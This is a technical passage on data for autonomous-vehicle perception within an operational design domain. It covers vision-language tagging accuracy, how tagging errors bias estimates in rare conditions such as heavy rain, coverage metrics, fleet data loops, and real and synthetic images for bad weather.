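Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 232 conditions, many of them from ISO 34503, with ten images of each. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of the labelled conditions. On weather, the models found between 32% and 77%, but the test had only 120 weather images. The prompt mattered as much as the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 40% when it received all 232 conditions in one list, and 73% when five separate prompts each covered one group of conditions and set out the reasoning steps. Asking for the road type first and then allowing only conditions that fit it cut the figure to 22%, because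 an early mistake ruled out the right answer.

Each image had only one label, so the test didn't penalise a model for naming conditions that weren't there. Ünal and colleagues consider the models usable for offline work with human oversight, but not as a vehicle's only check that it is within its ODD. Newer models may well do better.

In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled 7,450 images that people had also labelled. Its labels matched the human ones for time of day in every image, for visibility in 88.7%, for weather in 83.6% and for road structure in 82.3%. These averages are weak evidence of how well the model labels rare conditions. If 83.6% of the images showed clear weather, a tagger that always answered "clear" would match the human weather labels just as often.

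*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) breaks the same model's accuracy down by condition, using 100 images from northern Europe for each:

| Weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The model missed nearly all light fog at night, even though any answer of "fog" counted as correct. It also mislabelled 104 of the 200 clear images, 53 of them as snow. In 47 of those 53 it described the road as snow-covered, so it had probably taken snow on the ground for falling snow. A clearer definition in the prompt might fix the snow errors, but it wouldn't help the model detect the fog it missed.

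### Changes within a clip and attributes of single objects

On one 40-minute trip in the Ann Arbor data, it rained only in the first half, so a single weather tag for the whole trip would be wrong half the time. Tagging each frame separately avoids this, but the tags may then change when the weather hasn't. *AnchorReasoning* smooths the tags by keeping weather and visibility consistent within each video and correcting isolated changes in road-structure tags. Smoothing can erase real changes, such as the few seconds a car spends in a tunnel. It is safer to smooth over a fixed number of seconds, chosen separately for each attribute, and to keep the original tags.

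Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish conditions of the environment, such as weather and lighting, from attributes of the annotated objects, such as occlusion and lane. One image can contain a fully visible pedestrian and another who is 60% hidden, so a stratum based on occlusion has to consist of objects rather than images. Occlusion labels are also rough, because an annotator has to guess where the hidden part of a pedestrian ends and can't tell 70% hidden from 70.1% by eye.

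Conditions affect the object labels too. For example, annotators find it harder to confirm distant signs in the dark. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a detector missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. A sign that both the annotator and the detector overlook isn't counted as missed, so the true night figure may be higher.

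### How wrong tags contaminate a rare stratum

Suppose 1% of 100,000 images show heavy rain. A tagger tags 90% of the heavy-rain images (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the others untagged (its specificity).

| | Tagged heavy rain | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other weather | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The tagger labels about 98% of all images correctly, but only 900 of the 2,880 images it tags as heavy rain, or 31%, show heavy rain. The other 1,980 are only 2% of the images without heavy rain, but they outnumber the correct tags because images without heavy rain are 99 times as common as images with it.

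Now suppose each image shows one vehicle, and the perception model misses 10% of vehicles in heavy rain and 1% elsewhere. If tagging errors are independent of detection errors, the tagged stratum shows:

miss rate = 0.3125 × 10% + 0.6875 × 1% = 3.8%

A requirement of at most 5% misses in heavy rain would pass this model, which in fact misses twice that many.

Even if the tagger found every heavy-rain image, only 34% of its heavy-rain tags would be correct, whereas raising its specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to 90%. The wipers in Ann Arbor were about as accurate as this tagger, and they would work well for a common condition. If it rained 10% of the time, 85% of the "rain" tags would be correct.

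In *AnchorReasoning*, a colour rule for traffic lights found only 42% of yellow lights in one part of the data, but 95% of its yellow tags were correct. A looser rule found 87%, but only 6% of its yellow tags were correct, mostly because it tagged red lights as yellow. The dataset's developers kept the strict rule and had people label the yellow lights.

### Correcting the result with an audit

An audit compares a random sample of tagged images with a more reliable source. Suppose developers check 400 of the 2,880 tagged images and find that 125 show heavy rain. The genuine share q is then 125/400, or 31.25%, and they can solve the equation above for the rate they want:

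miss rate in heavy rain = (miss rate in tagged images − (1 − q) × miss rate elsewhere) / q

The miss rate outside heavy rain is estimated from the untagged images at 1.01%, which is slightly too high because a few of them show heavy rain. With q = 0.3125, the corrected miss rate for heavy rain is (3.81% − 0.6875 × 1.01%) / 0.3125, or about 10%. With 400 checks, the 95% interval for q runs from about 27% to 36%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected miss rate anywhere between 8.8% and 11.5%.

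The formula assumes that the wrongly tagged images are as easy as the untagged ones, but many of them probably show moderate rain or spray, which also make vehicles harder to detect. If the model missed 4% of vehicles in those images, the miss rate in the tagged stratum would be 5.9% and the formula would give about 17%, well above the true 10%. Context also influences taggers. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that vision-language models answered questions about driving more accurately for night scenes than for clear days, probably because the expected answer for night scenes is very often yes.

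Developers can avoid the assumption by checking all 2,880 tagged images and measuring the miss rate only on the 900 or so that really show heavy rain. This takes less than 3% of the work of checking the whole dataset, but it leaves out the 100 heavy-rain images that the tagger missed, which may be the hardest. If the model missed 30% of vehicles in those images, the true miss rate for heavy rain would be 12%. A random sample of 1,000 untagged images would contain only about one heavy-rain image, so it makes more sense to search the untagged images taken with the wipers running.

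The audit also needs a better reference than the tagger. For rain intensity that means measurements, since human annotators disagree about where "heavy" begins.

### Matching data to a formal ODD

Once recordings have tags, software can select the ones that belong to the ODD. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a doctoral project at the Technical University of Ilmenau, proposes defining the ODD formally as a set of scenarios for this purpose. Each scenario combines a motion model for the vehicle, motion models for the other road users, and a description of the environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. A motion model specifies where something can be, how fast it can go and what paths it can take. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway.

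A support function then maps each scenario to the recordings that show it. Rabe uses it to define three properties of a dataset: completeness (whether the data cover the ODD), sufficient support (whether a scenario has a minimum number of recordings), and support distribution (whether the data represent the ODD without bias). Developers start from a description in plain language, break it down into dimensions such as road type and weather, write the formal scenarios, and analyse an existing dataset along the same dimensions. Finally, they remove recordings not needed for the ODD and collect any that are missing. A reviewer can trace a scenario to its recordings, or a recording to the scenario that justifies keeping it.

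Rabe expects this selection to shrink datasets substantially without hurting performance, but the planned tests on three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, have not yet been done. The quality of the selection is limited by the quality of the tags, and few datasets record light levels in lux.

If an ODD excludes heavy rain, filtering the data with the tagger from the example would discard 1,980 acceptable images. This is only 2% of the data, but these images are probably among the wettest the ODD permits, and the model most needs training on such images. If an ODD includes heavy rain and requires at least 1,000 recordings of it, 1,000 tagged recordings would appear to meet the minimum, but only about 310 would actually show heavy rain. Developers would need about 3,200 tagged recordings to get 1,000 real ones.

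## Measuring how much of the domain the data cover

Coverage is the share of an ODD that a dataset represents. All but one of the common measures take the form

coverage = listed items that appear in the data / listed items that can occur in the ODD

and differ in what counts as an item and how much weight it gets. The denominator depends on a list of attributes and values that somebody has drawn up, so a percentage is meaningless without that list.

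The feature table for the stop-sign detector shows how much the choice of item matters. It has four values each for rain, fog and glare angle, and three for each other feature. DR5 requires every viable combination.

| Item | Number of items | Fewest images that can contain them all |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 21 | 4 |
| Pairs of values | 183 | Between 16 and 25 |
| Triples of values | 847 | At least 64 |
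| Cells (one value for every feature) | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| Cells for each of 43 sign classes | 74,304 | 74,304 |

The last column assumes one sign per image and, like the counts, ignores impossible combinations. The number of pairs of values is 3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9, because three pairs of attributes have 4 × 4 combinations of values, nine have 4 × 3 and three have 3 × 3. Rain and fog alone need 16 images, since each image shows only one combination of the two. Twenty-five images are enough because a standard experimental design with 25 rows contains every pair of values for six attributes with up to five values each.

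### Single values, cells and combinations

The simplest measure is the number of listed values that appear in the data, divided by the total number listed. A score of 100% means every value occurs at least once, but heavy rain might occur only in images that also show heavy fog. Hawkins reports too few images with heavy rain, which is a shortfall in a single value, although DR5 is about combinations. The table that should show the distribution has columns for only rain, fog and glare angle, and it has dashes where the counts should be, so nobody can calculate the coverage of his example.

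Full-grid coverage is the number of cells with at least one image divided by the number of possible cells. At 100%, every combination of listed values occurs at least once. That leaves open how much conditions vary within a cell, and whether one image is enough. The 52,000 images in the example amount to about 30 per cell, which sounds comfortable. But there are 74,304 cells once sign class is included, so the dataset could fill at most 70% of them even if no two images shared a cell. The real figure would be far lower, because most images show ordinary conditions. (These counts predate the removal of foreign signs and the merging of the wildlife warnings.)

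Longer lists quickly make the full grid hopeless. Twenty attributes with three values each produce about 3.5 billion cells, as Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate. The same list has only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, which is an arithmetical slip.)

This is the appeal of t-way combinatorial coverage, which *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset:

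t-way coverage = t-way combinations that appear / valid t-way combinations

When t = 1, t-way coverage counts single attribute values, and when t equals the number of attributes, it counts every combination in the full grid. Pairwise coverage (t = 2) takes relatively few images because each image covers many pairs of values. For example, an image of a stop sign described by six attributes covers 15 pairs.

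Even 100% pairwise coverage does not guarantee that the data include every combination of three conditions. A dataset might show obscured signs in fog by day, unobscured signs in fog after dark, and obscured signs on clear nights. It would then contain every pairing of obscured signs, fog and darkness, but no obscured sign in fog after dark, a combination that Hawkins's independent testers add on purpose. Each image contains 20 triples, so 25 images that cover every pair can cover at most 500 of the 847 triples.

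Combinatorial testing comes from conventional software, where it has a good record of finding faults. A program often fails when two particular settings are combined, but a detector can fail more gradually. Fog, darkness and a branch across the sign each remove some information from the image, and the loss may become critical only when all three are present. Covering every pair of values is a reasonable minimum for the whole list of attributes, but engineers should require triples, or whole cells, for attributes that degrade the image in similar ways.

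### Weighting combinations by importance

One image of a dangerous combination counts for as much as one of a harmless combination in all these measures. Cheng and colleagues let experts give each value a weight, and multiply the weights to find how many images a combination needs. For pairs, their measure is:

images required for a pair = weight of first value × weight of second value

coverage = sum over pairs of min(images present, images required) / sum over pairs of images required

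If heavy fog and darkness each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of heavy fog in the dark. The minimum in the formula stops a surplus of sunny images from making up for missing foggy ones. A score of 100% means every pair has its required number of images. The measure works for any number k of attributes at a time, so Cheng and colleagues call it k-projection coverage.

Their small example has six data points and three attributes with three values each, all with a weight of 2. The points score 15/18 (83%) on single values and 18/108 (17%) on pairs. The same formula gives 6/216 (3%) for the full grid. A report of "83% coverage" is therefore ambiguous unless it states k, the number of attributes combined.

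The weights are expert judgements, and multiplying them limits what experts can express. Low sun on a wet road may be much worse than either condition alone, but experts can require more images of it only by raising the weight of low sun or of wet roads, which also raises the requirement for every other pair that includes that condition. Setting a separate minimum for the combination would be simpler. Expert weights don't determine how large such minimums need to be, which is a statistical question.

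Cheng and colleagues also built a prototype for a detector of cars ahead. It considers weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, and whether there is a car ahead or an oncoming one. They began with five images, and an optimiser repeatedly chose the combination that would raise pairwise coverage most. Coverage reached 100% after they added six synthetic images. The resulting 11 images contain all 69 possible pairs but leave at least 61 of the 72 possible cells empty.

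### Excluding impossible combinations

The attributes in that prototype give 70 pairs of values, but some are impossible, such as a car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Cheng and colleagues write these restrictions as logical constraints and remove from the denominator any pair that appears in no permitted cell. Software has to check whole cells because two values that don't conflict directly can still be impossible together, if every value of some third attribute conflicts with one of them.

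A single exclusion can change the coverage score a great deal. In the stop-sign table, someone might argue that there is no glare in the dark. Excluding glare in the dark removes three of the 183 pairs, but 432 of the 1,728 cells in the full grid. The coverage of a dataset that fills 648 of the remaining cells would rise from 37.5% to 50% without a new image. The argument is also wrong if "glare" includes oncoming headlights.

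Each exclusion therefore needs a written reason based on physics, geometry or the definition of the attributes. The absence of a combination from the data is not enough, because combinations that are merely rare can be absent too. A traffic law is not enough either, since people break traffic laws. Developers can also search the data for images tagged with an excluded combination. If they find one, either the tags or the exclusion must be wrong.

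### Weighting combinations by exposure

Instead of importance, developers can weight each cell by its exposure, the share of real driving that falls in it:

exposure-weighted coverage = sum of the exposures of all cells that contain data

Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, developed a version for test scenarios. A scenario such as a car crossing a junction has continuous parameters, including speed and starting position, each with a probability distribution estimated from traffic data. Engineers divide each parameter's range into bins and test one value from each bin. The test value earns the probability that the parameter falls in its bin:

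contribution of a test value = ∫ f(x) dx, from the lower to the upper edge of the bin

where f is the probability density. These contributions determine the coverage of each concrete test, and engineers add up the tests to get the coverage of the scenario and then of the ODD. A clustering algorithm, k-means, places the test values so that they lie close to the values that occur in traffic, which Weissensteiner and colleagues report requires significantly fewer scenarios.

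A score of 100% means that every condition with a known probability is represented in the tests. But high scores are easy to reach. If each of the six features in the stop-sign table is at its mildest value 90% of the time, independently of the others, the cell in which all six are mild accounts for 0.9⁶, or 53%, of driving. Adding every cell with one or two adverse features brings the total to 109 cells, which make up 6% of the grid but 98.4% of driving. The remaining 1.6% consists of combinations of three or more adverse features, such as an obscured sign in fog after dark.

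Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, suggest coverage thresholds such as 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. Using such a threshold as the only criterion is risky for perception, because if heavy fog makes up 0.2% of driving, a dataset with no heavy fog could pass.

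The probabilities can also be wrong. The basic version of the sampling method treats parameters as independent, but weather and time of day are not. If 2% of driving is in fog and 5% is at dawn, independence implies that foggy dawns make up 0.1% of driving. If half of all fog occurs at dawn, the true figure is 1%. A condition that never appears in the traffic data may get a probability of zero, so leaving it out doesn't lower the measured coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) separates coverage of the ODD from coverage of the driving data, because a scenario database can describe everything in the recordings and still miss part of the ODD.

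### Modelling the whole ODD as a probability distribution

Exposure weighting needs a probability for each of the 1,728 cells, which are too many to estimate separately. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* (Smart and Stetson, 2021) proposed calculating the risk of an ODD by summing the risks of its component scenarios. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from the German company ITPower Solutions, describes how to obtain the cell probabilities.

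Engineers first list the objects and conditions in the ODD, with their attributes and values. They then look up how often each value occurs overall, for example by getting the annual frequency of snow from a weather service. Finally, they describe how the attributes depend on one another, and software calculates a joint distribution that matches the frequencies and, as far as possible, the dependencies.

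Some dependencies are logical. Assume that it is cold 40% of the time and snows 5% of the time, and that it never snows when it is warm. The joint distribution is then fully determined:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Had the engineers treated the two attributes as independent, 3% of the tests would have shown snow in warm weather.

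Other dependencies are looser. Temperature tends to follow a curve over the day, with a peak around midday. If F(t) is the temperature on that curve at time t, the software looks for the joint distribution p that minimises

sum over all temperatures T and times t of p(T, t) × |T − F(t)|

while keeping the known frequencies of each temperature and each time of day. A noise setting then spreads the distribution around the curve, since some nights are warmer than some afternoons. If engineers split a value into finer ones, the software recalculates the probabilities, which saves them from maintaining large tables by hand.

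Engineers can draw test cases from the model so that each condition appears about as often as it would in operation. They can also sort existing tests into the model's cells and reweight the results, as with the heavy-rain results for stop signs, provided every cell with non-negligible probability contains at least one test.

Developers need both a test set sampled by likelihood, to estimate accuracy, and a combinatorial one, to find failures in unusual combinations of conditions. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing because a set chosen to contain every pair has unrealistic proportions, and reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better in earlier experiments on a simple example. The criticism is right about estimating accuracy, but sampling by likelihood is poor at finding failures in unusual combinations. A condition with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37%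 chance of being absent from 1,000 random tests.

Engineers can also use the model to generate tests for a requirement that must hold separately for each condition or group. They fix the value of one attribute, such as rain intensity or, in Wiesbrock's example, the skin colour of a person on the railway track, and draw the other attributes from their distribution given that value. The system must meet the limit for every value of the fixed attribute.

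Like Belcaid and colleagues, Wiesbrock wants training data to match the natural distribution. Developers who deliberately over-sample difficult conditions can still compare their data with that distribution to distinguish the departures they intended from accidental ones.

Wiesbrock's worked example models a railway, including track curvature, signals, crossings and weather. Many of its distributions are simple placeholders, and it ignores dependencies such as cars slowing down near a crossing. A research project used a rudimentary model to generate test cases for a railway object detector, but Wiesbrock says the next step is to test the approach thoroughly on a concrete AI system and compare it with conventional methods.

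### Distance in a model's feature space

All the measures so far depend on attributes that people have named. A neural network also converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images that the network treats as similar lie close together in the space these numbers define. Developers can measure coverage there with a set of reference images from the ODD and a chosen distance r:

feature-space coverage = reference images with a dataset image within distance r / all reference images

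At 100% coverage, every reference image has a close neighbour in the dataset. A density version of this measure requires several neighbours instead of one. Either version can reveal a gap that no attribute describes, such as a lack of images showing an unusual road surface.

The score doesn't measure coverage of conditions missing from the reference images, and it doesn't reflect differences that the network fails to detect. If the network barely responds to a distant motorcycle, images with and without one lie close together, and a dataset with no distant motorcycles appears complete. Retraining the network changes the distances, so the score can change while the data stay the same. Increasing r also raises the score.

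Related measures record which of a network's internal units, or neurons, the test images activate. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, point out that these measures require access to the system's internals, which an outside tester may not have. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the measures have much direct benefit, because nobody can control what an individual neuron represents. A score of 100% on neurons does not clearly show how well the images cover conditions such as rain or fog. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023) also finds yes-or-no coverage of a network's internals hard to interpret, and proposes measuring how far an input lies outside the distribution instead. Such distances are most useful for picking out unusual images for a person to inspect.

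### How to raise a score without new data

The easiest way to raise measured coverage without adding data is to widen the bins. If a dataset contains every rain value except "high", it covers three of the four values, or 75%. Merging "medium" and "high" into "medium or above" raises coverage to 100%.

Coverage of a numerical attribute also depends on how its range is divided into bins. ASAM's *Coverage*, part of the documentation for a language that describes driving scenarios, lets the user choose the bin width. Its example divides speeds from 10 to 130 km/h into steps of 10, which makes 12 bins. One test at 70 km/h fills one of these 12 bins, but it would achieve full coverage if the whole range were a single bin.

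Weissensteiner and Stettinger guard against this by adding a second criterion, the variance within each bin. If speeds are spread evenly over the range, the single bin has a standard deviation of about 35 km/h, against about 3 km/h for each of the 12 narrow ones. If two developers both claim 100% coverage, the variance shows who used coarser bins. It can't show whether the bins are narrow enough for the detector, because performance might change sharply within a small range. Weissensteiner and Stettinger also cite a perception experiment by Mori and colleagues as evidence that some ways of dividing parameters into bins can't support a sufficient safety argument.

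Removing an attribute can also raise the coverage score. A dataset that fills 400 of the 1,728 stop-sign cells has 23% coverage. Removing the damage attribute leaves 576 cells, and the same images fill between 134 and 400 of them, so coverage can't fall and can rise as high as 69%.

Adding an irrelevant attribute can also raise pairwise coverage. Suppose the data contain 150 of the 183 pairs, or 82%. Adding the day of the week creates 7 × 21 = 147 new pairs, one for each combination of a day and an existing attribute value. A large dataset recorded throughout the week will probably contain nearly all of them. If it contains every one, coverage rises to 297 out of 330, or 90%, although the same 33 pairs are still missing.

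Labelling errors also inflate coverage scores, because one wrongly tagged image is enough to make an empty cell count as covered. People should check the images in cells that contain only a few.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing an attribute until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each cell. He admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and it requires knowing how the system performs before testing it. Developers can still apply the rule in part by splitting any bin in which early tests show the miss rate rising from one end to the other. They should also put a bin edge at every limit in the ODD, since a bin for rain of 2 to 5 mm/h would mix permitted and forbidden conditions for the motorway function. If they fix the attributes and edges before counting, and record the reason for any later change, a reviewer can tell whether a higher score came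 from new data.

### Whether higher coverage means fewer failures

Experimental support for combinatorial coverage is limited. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They found that combinatorial coverage could help select test sets that were hard for a model, training sets that made models more robust, and data for adapting a model to a new domain. This is direct evidence that coverage can be useful, but isolated digits are far simpler than road scenes.

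*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. It also uses a measure that compares two datasets, which for a test set and a training set is:

set-difference coverage = t-way combinations in the test data but not in the training data / t-way combinations in the test data

A measure that identifies the test images showing combinations absent from the training data is a better candidate for predicting failures than a single score. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, as its title indicates, found that coverage measures predict classification errors better when combined with a learned measure of similarity. This is plausible because a plain count treats every missing combination as equally unfamiliar, even if the training data include many images that differ only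 slightly.

None of this shows how much a road detector's miss rate falls when its training data cover more pairs. Cheng and colleagues' prototype is about driving, but they measured only coverage, not the detector's performance.

An average score could easily hide the effect. If the pairs missing from the training data make up 0.5% of the test images, even total failure on those images raises the overall miss rate by at most half a percentage point. Dataset size is a further complication because larger datasets tend to have higher coverage and to produce better models.

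Developers can run a fairer experiment on their own detector by training it several times on subsets of the same size, each leaving out a different group of pairs, and comparing the miss rates on test images that show those pairs. If leaving out a pair makes no difference, the model probably needs only a few examples of it. If the miss rate jumps, it is worth paying to collect images of that pair.

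## Filling gaps with targeted collection and synthetic data

Suppose the coverage report for the stop-sign detector shows almost no signs in high rain, which is the shortage Hawkins describes. Developers can obtain more images in five ways, or they can remove high rain from the ODD:

| Option | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drive where and when the condition occurs | Crews, vehicles and waiting for the weather | The images all come from a few places and a few storms |
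| Search the fleet's recordings | Storage, searching and labelling | The search finds only what its tags or queries describe |
| Stage the condition on a test track | Use of a specialised site | The staged condition differs from the natural one |
| Transform existing images | Computing, and checking the results | The weather changes but the traffic does not |
| Simulate the whole scene | Building and calibrating the simulator | The model responds to features that exist only in the simulator |
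| Remove the condition from the ODD | Less time in service | The condition sets in during a journey |

The data need to include some heavy rain even if the operational design domain excludes it. The vehicle still has to notice when the rain becomes too heavy, and it has to see the road while it hands over control or comes to a stop.

### Collecting real images

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Participants said that sorting camera data by the ODD's descriptions reveals what is missing, and that engineers select more samples from parts of the ODD where the model performs poorly, such as night or snow. Images of animals were difficult to collect because someone had to find the few relevant frames among all the recordings. Another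 participant asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians, who vary in size, surroundings and appearance. Each of these remarks came from only one or two people, so they show that ODD-driven collection happens but not how common it is.

More recently, Abbaspour and colleagues described software that does much of the searching. It filters recordings by metadata and map data, and uses a model that relates images to text, so an engineer can search for phrases such as "deer beside the road". Such searches probably work worst in conditions that are hard to see, as the tagging tests on light fog at night suggest.

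If the existing recordings don't contain a required condition, a crew has to drive in it and record it. Suppose high rain makes up 0.5% of driving and a car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles. Collecting 1,000 signs in high rain takes 400,000 miles of ordinary driving. Crews who follow the forecast and spend 10% of their miles in high rain need only 20,000 miles, but they may record the same few storms many times. Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning collection as a sequence of decisions that minimises the distance driven while covering as many required conditions as possible.

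Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that fewer people drive or walk in fog, so each image contains fewer objects. A data requirement for fog should therefore set a minimum number of both images and objects.

Test tracks can produce rain on demand, but its intensity may not match the setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* reports that settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h at the CARISSMA test site produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. Rain can also vary within a few metres. In a rain field of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, the two most suitable test paths were equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. Changing the nozzles also changes the drop size. In one experiment the paper reviews, a lidar (a laser scanner) received fewer returns from a target as the rain increased, then more again at 120 mm/h, which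 the experimenters attributed to a different nozzle configuration. Developers who stage rain should measure it along the sensor's line of sight.

### What a fleet data loop selects

In a fleet data loop, vehicles in service send back data from situations the model seems to have got wrong. People or software relabel the data, developers retrain the model and install it in the vehicles, and the cycle repeats. The vehicle has no correct label to compare with the model's output, so the loop relies on indirect signs of error, such as low confidence or an input unlike the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo uses a separate "Critic" model to flag poor driving.

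Selecting by error changes the distribution of the data. Take the detector that misses 20% of frames in heavy rain and 3% elsewhere, with heavy rain making up 2% of encounters. If the loop collects every missed frame:

share of heavy rain in the selection = (0.02 × 20%) / (0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 3%) = 12%

Heavy rain is now six times as common in the data as on the road, which is useful for training. But the selected frames aren't typical of heavy rain, because they were chosen where the model failed, and the next version of the model will produce a different selection.

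Frames selected because the old model missed them make a misleading test set for comparing it with a new one. Suppose the new model also misses 3.3% of frames overall, but its misses are unrelated to the old model's. It will miss only about 3.3% of the selected frames, so it will appear to have eliminated nearly all the errors although it is no better overall.

The loop also overlooks some errors. When the model misses a sign, it often produces no box, so there is no low confidence score to flag. If the car detects the sign as it gets closer, software can mark the earlier misses, but a sign that the car never detects may never be flagged. Developers therefore still need a random sample of ordinary driving for testing. Reweighting the selected frames (importance sampling) can correct for how they were chosen only if every frame had some chance of selection.

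### Labelling bad-weather recordings automatically

Collected images still need labels. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) tested whether a large general-purpose model could supply them. Their car had five cameras and drove four kinds of route, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. A campus route in good light brought the total to 25 scenarios. They took two frames a second, which gave 156,345 images, and labelled 750 by hand for testing, 30 for each scenario.

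SAM3, a large model that finds objects named in a text prompt, then labelled the other images. The researchers used its labels to continue training YOLOv8, a much smaller detector that can run in a vehicle. The scores below are mAP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than using 0.5 alone.

| Scenario | YOLOv8 before | YOLOv8 after | Gain in points | SAM3 |
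|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential, direct sunlight | 27.0 | 59.7 | 32.7 | 60.4 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 | 55.7 |
| Average of 24 adverse scenarios | 34.2 | 50.2 | 16.0 | 56.1 |

Gohari and colleagues give exact gains for these two scenarios and plot the rest on a chart.

Adaptation to bad weather probably explains only part of the average gain of 16 points. Before the extra training, YOLOv8 scored 41.7% on the campus route in good light and averaged 34.3% there in the six adverse conditions. That drop of about 7 points is less than half the average gain. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to this car's cameras. The test also discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5, so training that only made the detector more confident could have raised its score.

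The test images come from the same drives as the training images, so the study is weak evidence about new roads. Ouattara and colleagues' test of their weather classifier has the same weakness. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work in which the scores of models that draw maps while driving dropped significantly when the training and test data came from different places. The gains for single scenarios are also uncertain, because 30 images contain about 127 objects on average, and most are cars. If a scenario contains only one bus, finding or missing it can shift the mAP by 12.5 points or more.

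SAM3's weaknesses also limit the method. It averaged 45.0% in scenes with no light, compared with at least 53.8% in every other adverse condition, and scored 26.8% on the unlit highway. The automatic labels are therefore likely to be worst at night, where YOLOv8 also did worst. It makes sense to label most of the data automatically and save human labelling for such conditions.

### Synthetic images for training

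Synthetic training images are worth using if they improve performance on real images, however artificial they look. Mohamed and Huang add fog to clear images with a standard optical model, in which fog weakens the light from an object and adds its own:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × colour of the fog

t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a sign 80 metres away keeps 9%. The method needs a distance for every pixel. Earlier methods often took these distances from lidar, whose limited range left the far background implausibly clear. Mohamed and Huang estimate them from the image instead.

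People preferred the simulated fog images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but this didn't guarantee better detection. At the default learning rate, detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real fog did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. (The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model.) Raising the rate tenfold reduced the harm, and the best result was 0.0117 mAP above real data alone, or about one percentage point. Mixing fog densities also helped, since using 75% of the images with mixed densities gave results not statistically different from using all of them with a single density.

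Developers can also simulate the whole scene. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) replays the same traffic in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, which is practically impossible on a real road. The simulated images don't look realistic enough, so the method passes them through a generative image model. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists other differences between synthetic and real data, including sensor characteristics, backgrounds and the arrangement of scenes. Transforming real images avoids some of these differences because it keeps the real objects and backgrounds, but a clear-weather image changed to show fog still contains clear-weather traffic.

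Models trained only on simulated data often fail on real roads. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on data from the CARLA simulator performed poorly on real data, but adding even small amounts of real data to the training set improved them markedly.

A good experiment also compares a compute-intensive generator with a simpler method. *FrozenDrive* (2026) generates rainy and nighttime versions of normal nuScenes scenes, and compares training on them with training on the original images alone and on images altered by hand-made filters. It reports better driving performance with its generated images. The comparison with filters is needed to tell whether the gain required a generative model.

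### Synthetic images for testing

In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) want synthetic tests to reveal real safety problems, and a test that finds none to be strong evidence of safe behaviour in the real world. They found that tuning the image generator increased the correlation between safety-critical errors on synthetic and real data.

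Similar miss rates are not enough. Suppose developers have 1,000 images of signs in real rain, each with a synthetic counterpart:

| | Missed in synthetic rain | Detected in synthetic rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in real rain | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Detected in real rain | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model misses 10% of signs in both real and synthetic rain, but the synthetic test finds only 40 of the 100 real failures. If developers retrained the model until it detected every sign in synthetic rain, it could still miss the other 60 signs in real rain.

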